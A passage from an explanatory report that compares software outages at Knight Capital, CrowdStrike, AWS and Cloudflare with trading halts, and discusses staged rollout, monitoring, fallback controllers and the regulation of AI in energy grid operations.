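The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or that appear to be errors or duplicates. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The rule was already in force when Knight's servers failed. Five months earlier, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

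A pre-set limit acts automatically, but a kill switch may need a person to decide when to use it. Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because its servers kept sending new ones and exchanges had already completed millions of trades. Knight also needed to block new orders, and its technicians needed clear instructions on when to disconnect the system.

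### Trading halts and the magnet effect

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% in one day the previous October. Before 2020 these halts had occurred only once, in 1997, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020). Under the present rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to introduce pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far.

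Critics worry about a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it about. Suppose the market is 6% down. Let s be the discount a trader must accept to sell at once, d the further loss if a halt traps the trader, and q the chance of a halt. Selling immediately pays if

q × d > s

With s at 0.5% and d at 5%, the trader should sell once q, the chance of a halt, exceeds 10%. Each sale also pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises q for the other traders.

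The evidence comes mostly from the four halts of March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, price falls seemed to accelerate as they neared the 7% threshold, which is consistent with a magnet effect. But markets that are falling fast anyway are more likely to reach the threshold. On three of the four days, prices then stayed near the 7% level for most of the rest of the session, but on 16 March they later fell almost twice as far.

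Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges examined individual trades and quotes around these halts. They found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, which is evidence against the magnet effect. Selling pressure also eased once trading resumed. The federation represents the exchanges that operate the halts, so it has an interest in the result, though its data are more detailed than a chart of the index.

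By contrast, MIT Sloan reports that a theoretical model by the economist Hui Chen and co-authors found that prices were generally lower in a simulated market with a halt rule than in one without it. Overall, the evidence is stronger for brief pauses when buyers have temporarily disappeared than for halts during a real economic shock. A US advisory committee warned that a five-second pause could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

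A similar problem could arise in the Dutch imbalance market. If TenneT announced that it would stop publishing balancing data once swings reached a certain size, traders might respond more strongly as swings approached that size.

### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it sent customers a file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour for the software to look for. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the file still affected about 8.5 million machines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes computers repeatedly crashing and restarting, with disruption at hospitals and airlines.

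CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a file format that had 21 fields, for which the program supplied only 20 values. In tests and in earlier files, the 21st field had accepted any value, so the program never needed to read it. The July file required a particular value in that field, so the program tried to read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also built for 21 values. The file contained fixed rules and was separate from the machine-learning models in CrowdStrike's product.

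Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it. A crashed machine often could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to start it in safe mode and delete the file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks could also each need a separate recovery key. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the Windows machines running the company's software were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These figures include machines that never crashed, so the share still offline must have been higher among those that did.

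### Amazon's deleted address

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), existing automation deleted information it still needed. AWS rents computing power to other companies, and many of its services in Northern Virginia depend on a database called DynamoDB. Other software finds the database through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One program regularly writes a plan for the database's addresses, and three others apply the plans.

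AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of those three programs interfered with each other on the night of 19 October 2025. The first checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but was then badly delayed. Meanwhile, the second applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second deleted that old plan while it was in use. The deletion left the database with no address, and the automation could not repair the error.

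Engineers found the source after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Full recovery took more than 14 hours because the restored systems could not handle the backlog. The software that starts new virtual computers had lost contact with many of its physical servers and tried to reconnect to them all. Its requests expired before it could complete them, so it queued new ones.

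An example with invented numbers shows how such a system can get stuck. Suppose 100,000 servers ask to reconnect at once, the software can process 500 requests a minute, and each request expires after ten minutes. The first 5,000 succeed. After that, every request has expired by the time it reaches the front of the queue, and its replacement joins the back. If expired requests take as long to process as valid ones, the software keeps running at full capacity but reconnects no more servers. Admitting 5,000 requests at a time would reconnect all the servers in 200 minutes.

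AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some machines, which cleared the queues. Later, a system that checks equipment began removing healthy machines from service because their network settings had not arrived yet, so engineers switched off its automatic response. AWS also disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. Returning to the previous version would not have helped, because the fault had existed unnoticed before that night.

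### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a program. Every few minutes, it sends its entire network a new file listing the model's inputs. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 inputs, and the software handling web traffic had room for 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

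The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automatic test detected the problem three minutes later. Diagnosis took much longer. Only part of the database had received the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down too. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and sent out an older one, which restored most traffic by 14:30. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer control panel, and service did not fully recover until 17:06.

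An older version of Cloudflare's software did not crash, but its model gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them all as likely bots. Websites that blocked bots could then turn away real people. This kind of failure is harder to notice than a crash because the software still produces an answer.

On 5 December a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare. While gradually releasing a security change, engineers found that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They used the kill switch to turn off the tool, and the command reached the whole network within seconds. Nobody had used the switch on the type of rule that ran the tool, and the command triggered an old programming error. Sites carrying 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned error messages, according to Cloudflare (2025). An alert came after three minutes, and engineers restored service by reversing the command about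 25 minutes after the outage began.

### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a small part of the system first. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the machines that crashed and then stopped, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to the rapid updates that described new threats.

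Cloudflare also released new software in stages, first to its employees and then to growing shares of customers, but changes to settings could reach 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that speed helps the company respond to attackers, but concludes that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. Staged rollout often omits configuration files and settings because they do not replace the program, although they can change its behaviour just as much. A retrained forecasting model may also arrive as a data file, with no change to the surrounding program.

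Automatic rollback needs a measurable sign of failure. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) describes how Cloudflare's engineers might use the share of requests that end in a server error, averaged over ten minutes, with a limit of 0.1%. If the error rate jumps from 0.05% to 0.15%, the average reaches the limit after five minutes. A total failure would push the average past the limit in less than a second. The company tests these triggers on data from past incidents to see how quickly they would have fired.

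The trigger has to measure the part of the system that received the update. If an update goes to 0.05% of servers and breaks them all, errors across the whole network rise by only 0.05 percentage points, but the error rate on the updated servers is 100%.

A small first stage can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects each machine independently with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once among n machines is

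1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A first stage of 100 machines has about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects one machine in 1,000. With 3,000 machines, the chance is 95%. Waiting longer works better than adding machines if the fault depends on conditions that have not occurred yet, such as the start of the exchange's new programme in the Knight case.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had extended gradual release and automatic rollback to most of its internal configuration changes. If the software cannot read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one where possible. The company also prepared emergency access to 18 important services, because its own security systems had slowed the repairs in 2025. More than 200 staff practised using that access in April.

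### Reversing the software and reversing its effects

The times below run from the start of the harm, except that the Flash Crash is timed from the start of the large sale.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to stop the cause or pause trading | Time to recover | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Positions visible at the opening | About 45 minutes | Loss was permanent | No automatic limit, and trades were final |
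| Flash Crash | Automatic pause after about 13 minutes | Immediate, for five seconds | Most shares by about 15:00 | Buyers returned |
| CrowdStrike | Not published | 78 minutes | Days for many machines | Crashed machines needed repair by hand |
| AWS | Staff responded at once, cause found in 50 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes | Backlogs overloaded restored systems |
| Cloudflare, November | 3 minutes | About 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes | Staff first suspected an attack |
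| Cloudflare, December | 3 minutes | 24 minutes | 25 minutes | One recent change, easily reversed |

Fast detection did not ensure fast recovery. Cloudflare noticed both of its outages after three minutes, but the November repair took far longer because staff did not know what to reverse. CrowdStrike withdrew its file faster than AWS restored its addresses, yet many of its customers waited days longer for their computers to work again.

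Rollback works best when fixing the fault also ends the harm. A visitor who gets an error page can usually load the website later, although a shop may have lost a sale. Knight still held unwanted positions after its orders stopped, and could get rid of them only at a loss. Exchanges can cancel some trades because they control the records, but this moves the loss to whoever had benefited. In energy operations, restoring an earlier charging schedule may end the problem by the next night, but it will not repair a transformer that has burned out.

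A more basic limit of the comparison with power grids is that a grid operator has to keep supply and demand equal at all times, whereas an exchange can stop completing trades for five seconds and a website can go offline while engineers repair it. If the 1 GW plant in the first section's example tripped and all balancing stopped for five seconds, as trading did in the E-Mini pause, the frequency would fall by about 0.25 Hz, five times the normal margin.

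A power exchange can suspend trading, but customers keep using electricity, so the grid operator still needs a way to decide which plants run. Some energy software is easier to stop. A battery owner can usually give up passive balancing and return to its schedule, and a pipeline may have hours of stored gas to draw on. A controller that balances the grid from second to second can be withdrawn only if another one takes over immediately.

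## Monitoring and rollback in energy operations

An energy company is less likely to need an emergency rollback if it hands control to new software gradually. Engineers first test the software in simulation, then run it in shadow mode, where it processes live data without acting. Next, the software only advises staff, then it controls a few units directly, and finally many. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends a similar order for AI connected to industrial equipment, starting on a test system, then moving to realistic equipment outside live operation, and then to the live system. CISA wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries.

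For a company with a hundred 5 MW batteries and new software to run them, the steps might look like this.

| Step | What the company measures | Reasons to stop | What the step cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Costs and broken limits on past and invented days | Any broken safety limit | Errors in the simulator itself |
| Shadow mode | Forecast errors, missing data, unsafe proposals | Larger errors than the existing method makes | How prices and equipment respond to the software's actions |
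| Advice only | Results of accepted and refused advice | Staff often have good reason to refuse | How the software performs without a person |
| Limited closed-loop control | Costs, wear and broken limits, compared with similar units | A broken limit, or frequent use of the old controller | Effects that need many units |
| Wider release | Total change in power per minute, prices, use of reserves | Larger swings or a greater need for reserves | Rare conditions and slow damage |

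Before each step begins, the company should set the conditions for stopping, because staff who want a project to succeed can usually explain away a bad result. It needs to measure harm as well as benefit. CISA gives a fictional example in which software predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It defines success as 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, although missing a failure could cost far more.

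### Simulation, shadow mode and advice

In simulation, engineers can try conditions that would be too dangerous to create on purpose, such as a power station failing on the coldest evening in 20 years. They should check the actions the optimiser chooses as well as random ones. The learned pipeline model of Adebiyi and colleagues looked accurate on random test cases, but most of the schedules chosen with it let the pressure fall too low.

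Shadow mode exposes new software to real sensor data, with its gaps and faults. It fits CISA's advice to send data out of the control network instead of giving AI permanent access to that network. But the results are easy to misread when equipment stores energy. Suppose the new software would sell 10 MWh from a battery at 18:00, but the old software, which still controls the battery, waits. The real battery stays full, so at 19:00 the new software proposes selling the same 10 MWh again. Counting both sales would overstate its earnings. Engineers can avoid this by tracking the charge the battery would have had, but they still cannot observe how the market would have responded to the sale.

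In the advice stage, good results may be partly due to the operators. If the software makes ten harmful proposals in 1,000 and operators refuse eight of them, the company records two harmful actions instead of the ten that would have happened without the operators. The company therefore has to judge the refused proposals too. If operators refuse fewer proposals over time, it also has to find out whether the software has improved or they have stopped checking.

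### Small trials and wide adoption

A successful trial on a few units provides almost no evidence about effects that appear only when many units act together. In the earlier charging example, a correlation of 0.01 between chargers raises the standard deviation of their total load from 25 kW to 35 kW in a trial of 100 chargers, an increase that few engineers would worry about. With 10,000 chargers, the same correlation raises it from 250 kW to 2.5 MW, even though each charger behaves as it did in the trial.

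A trial can even show a benefit that later reverses. In the earlier example of a 200 MW outage, the company's first 40 batteries would each cut the shortage by 5 MW, so the company could not tell from their results that all 100 would overshoot by 300 MW.

Expanding in smaller steps limits the overshoot. If the company doubles its batteries each time, it can go from the ideal 200 MW to 400 MW in one step. If it adds 50 MW at a time, its first overshoot is only 50 MW. Other companies may be expanding at the same time, so the overshoot could come earlier than the company expects from its own figures.

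Concentrating a trial of 50 chargers on one street, rather than spreading them across a city, can also reveal whether they overload a local transformer. Neither trial would reveal an effect on national prices or frequency, so the company has to rely on simulation for those until wide release.

### The rule of three

A long period without failure is weaker evidence than it seems. If software fails on any given day with probability p, independently of other days, the chance of n days without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which

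(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 days without failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3% a day, or slightly more than one failure a year. Showing that failures happen less than once in ten years would take about 11,000 days, or 30 years.

Running 100 batteries for 110 days also gives 11,000 battery-days, but this is much weaker evidence. The batteries share the same software and much the same weather, so they could all work for 110 days and then fail on the same evening.

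The calculation also assumes that every day is equally risky. If failures occur only on severely cold days and a region has five of these a year, 1,000 days include about 14 of them. The failure rate on those days could then be as high as 19%. If the company retrains the model every month, the 1,000 days are also spread over more than 30 versions. Engineers can learn faster by counting near misses, such as days when a safety filter blocked an action, because these happen more often than failures.

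### Limits on actions

A limit on each action restricts the damage from a fault that no test has found. For a battery, the simplest version restricts both its power and how fast that power can change:

|u(t)| ≤ U and |u(t) − u(t − 1)| ≤ r

where u(t) is the battery's power in minute t, U the most it may deliver or absorb, and r the ramp limit. Suppose a false price causes the software to order a 100 MW battery to discharge fully, and an alarm stops it after two minutes. Without a ramp limit, the battery has delivered 3.3 MWh by then. At 20% per minute, the rate in the withdrawn Dutch proposal, it reaches 40 MW and has delivered 0.7 MWh.

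The ramp limit should sit in the battery's own controller, where an update to the optimising software cannot remove it. It needs an exception for emergencies, because applying it to the stop command would delay the battery's return to zero by two minutes. A cumulative limit, such as a maximum energy per hour, catches a fault that makes many small changes in the same direction. Knight Capital's servers lacked an automatic limit of this kind.

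### Fallback controllers and handover

A fallback controller is a simpler, tested controller that takes over when the main one is taken out of service. CISA tells operators to set thresholds for returning to control without AI, for instance when the system's performance or safety drops too low. The fallback has to keep running in the background on current measurements, preferably with some sensors of its own, because switching controllers will not help if both read the same broken sensor.

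Regular tests matter because a standby can fail without anybody noticing. If it fails at a rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, it is out of order for a fraction of the time equal to roughly

λT / 2

A backup with a 1% chance of failing each month will be out of order about 6% of the time if it is tested yearly, and about 0.5% of the time if it is tested monthly. Without such tests, a backup can fail when it is needed, as some generating units' second-fuel systems did during the Texas storm. Some of those units had never run on their second fuel.

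The equipment must also stay in a condition that the fallback can manage. In the earlier pipeline example, a fallback designed for the higher pressure would take over a pipe at the lower pressure and need about 12 hours to refill it. The company would therefore have to limit how far the optimiser can lower the pressure, even if the lower pressure is safe while the optimiser is working.

Handover can itself cause a disturbance. Many conventional controllers calculate their output as

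u = K × e + I

where e is the current error, K sets how strongly the controller responds, and I builds up from past errors. While the controller is on standby, its corrections have no effect on the equipment, so I can drift far from a useful value. Suppose the main controller is running a compressor at 60%. The pressure is 3 bar too low, K is 2 percentage points per bar, and the fallback's I has drifted to 29. Its output would be 35%, and switching to it would cut the compressor's speed by 25 points at once. Engineers avoid this by setting I to 54 at the moment of handover, so that the fallback starts at 60% and adjusts from there. When the current output is itself dangerous, a jump straight to a safe setting is better.

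### Logs and the combined effect

CISA recommends keeping a timestamped log of each AI system's inputs and outputs, and giving the AI its own identity in the log so that engineers can tell its actions from a person's. The log should also record the model version, every action blocked by a limit, and every switch to the fallback. If the share of blocked actions rises from, say, 1% in spring to 8% in autumn, the model may be drifting even though no limit has been broken. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since a 2-kilobyte record every five seconds comes to about 13 gigabytes a year.

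Accurate clocks are essential when several companies respond to one another. If one company's clock is a minute slow, its log may show a battery responding to a swing that the battery had helped start.

A single company's logs don't show the combined effect of several companies' systems. Suppose five companies each plan to discharge 200 MW of batteries at 18:00. Each plan may be harmless alone, but together they add 1,000 MW in the same minute. The grid operator could spot this if companies gave it their planned power, their ramp rates and the name of their software provider. The provider matters because one bad update could affect batteries with many different owners, and the operator may need reserves for that, as it does for the loss of a large power station. If companies sent the data to the operator in confidence, they would avoid helping competitors coordinate their bids, which was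 the AEMC's concern about publishing each battery's stored energy.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Most grid operators have not reached the later steps. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the US think tank CSIS, cites international surveys in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their assets, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as demand forecasting. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice. ERCOT similarly describes machine learning as a way to give its operators real-time recommendations. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, sees AI moving from early pilots to growing operational use.

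A company's size may affect how carefully it tests. According to Stewart and colleagues, larger utilities can try several tools on their own test systems or with research institutions, and they manage risk in more structured ways. Smaller ones often buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. CISA soundly advises operators to negotiate contracts that disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off, but a small utility may be unable to get those terms.

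The learned chiller controller of Luo and colleagues, which has a safety filter and can return control to the old system, is the best-documented example of these safeguards in live use. The team also restricted the controller by leaving the number of chillers to hand-written rules. They did this without any failure having occurred, after comparing what the model could predict with what the decision required.

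Outsiders have a harder time learning when a company withdraws an AI tool. Ofgem, for example, removes company names from the findings of its AI workshops. If a tool disappeared between two of New York's half-yearly inventories, the regulator could at least ask why.

Many energy pilots probably end because they do not pay, so withdrawal is not always a sign of harm. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide to preparing utilities for AI, cites data from many industries in which 95% of organisations saw little or no measurable return on AI and only 5% of pilots had lasting value. It attributes most failures to a poor match between business needs and what the organisation could do. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, also found that AI would take time to realise its potential, according to *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration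 of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of gas or electricity. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

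The Commission's draft guidelines, open for consultation until 23 June 2026, interpret "safety component" narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its user must be an organisation that the authorities have designated as critical. Software that only cuts costs or improves efficiency does not count. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A model that retrains regularly could therefore lose its exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change.

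The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns as high-risk. It does not classify demand forecasting for grid optimisation as high-risk, nor predictive maintenance on gas pipelines where separate safety systems remain in place. The Commission also places a forecast of grid imbalances for each quarter of an hour outside the high-risk category because the link to harm is indirect, although it accepts that errors in the forecast could mislead traders, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply.

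Many unintended effects of optimisation are indirect, so the high-risk rules would probably miss them. A wider definition would risk covering too much, since almost any forecast can influence a trader. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that software optimising combustion in a household gas appliance does count as a safety component under the rules for products, because a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. An optimiser in one boiler can therefore face stricter rules than one that schedules thousands of batteries.

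The examples also leave some classifications open to dispute. The high-risk list includes anomaly detection that supports decisions about critical grid functions, while the other list includes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. A control-room tool could easily fit both descriptions.

### Rules in the US and Britain

In North America, NERC's mandatory reliability standards apply to power companies that use AI, but it is unsettled whether a violation caused by AI carries the same penalties as one caused by a human decision, according to Mondaq. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require companies to control access to critical grid systems and manage changes to them. Frequent model updates make change management difficult. If every retraining counted as a change, a model retrained nightly would need 365 reviews a year.

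Arizona's utility regulator opened the first state inquiry into AI in the energy industry. It asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October 2026. As of August, no state regulator had issued formal guidance on how utilities use AI in operations, and New York issued its order in September.

The voluntary joint guidance from CISA and its partners urges caution about AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice, and advises limiting such control unless a person is involved. It is stricter about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. That seems right, because these models can invent plausible data. But involving a person offers less protection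 when decisions are made every few seconds, because only automatic limits can act in time.

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), now in its second version, sets out good practice without adding legal duties. Existing licence conditions still bind companies whatever software they use. Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade association, had objected that the draft was too prescriptive. It wanted "could be" in place of "should be" and questioned whether every organisation needed to appoint an AI officer.

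Ofgem's guidance warns that AI systems cannot be fully tested or explained, whereas other software may be. This overstates the difference, since the software failures at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike came from inadequately tested conventional code. Since October 2025 Ofgem has held an AI Reg Lab every four months, where companies examine real or hypothetical uses of AI with a panel of experts. Taking part does not give a company approval to use its system. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that participants in July wanted people to remain accountable and wanted an auditable record of how AI produced its recommendations. They were discussing investment decisions, which allow far more time for review than control-room decisions. Ofgem has also proposed a technical sandbox, a controlled environment for testing AI before live use.

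Independent frameworks are meant to combine these requirements. The Center for International AI Governance and Innovation lists one, the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), which its developers published on the research-sharing site SSRN. They matched it to existing frameworks, including NERC's cybersecurity standards and the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk. This may save a utility from checking each one separately, but it does not show that the controls prevent failures.

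### The cost of caution

Critics of slow deployment point out that it also has costs. CSIS quotes the US government's AI Action Plan, which names slow adoption as a main obstacle to AI's economic benefits. CSIS also puts the cost of congested transmission lines in the United States at more than $20 billion a year. Suppose a tool would save €10,000 a day at full scale, and the company spends six months on trials at an average of a tenth of that scale. The company gives up about €1.6 million in savings. If a failure at full scale would cost €50 million, the trials are worthwhile only if they reduce its probability by more than about three percentage points. If the tool's worst failure would cost €50,000, the trials would cost far more than the failure they might prevent.

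The calculation supports matching the amount of testing to the possible harm, as both Ofgem and Stewart et al. recommend. However, it includes only the company's own losses. An overloaded line or a swing in frequency also harms people who gain nothing from the tool, which is a reason for more caution. CSIS calls for faster adoption but also recommends test environments and backup systems.

Delaying new software can also make the grid less safe, because the old method may be worse. Many operators use a fixed limit for each transmission line, although a line can carry more power in cool wind than in hot, still air. If the fixed limit is 100 MW and the true capacity varies from 90 to 120 MW, the limit wastes 20 MW on a cold, windy day and allows an overload of 10 MW on a hot, still one. Software that adjusts the limit to the weather could fix both problems. A cautious operator could let the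 software lower the limit immediately, since lowering it by mistake costs money but does not overload the line. The operator could then wait for a summer and a winter of accurate predictions before letting the software raise the limit.
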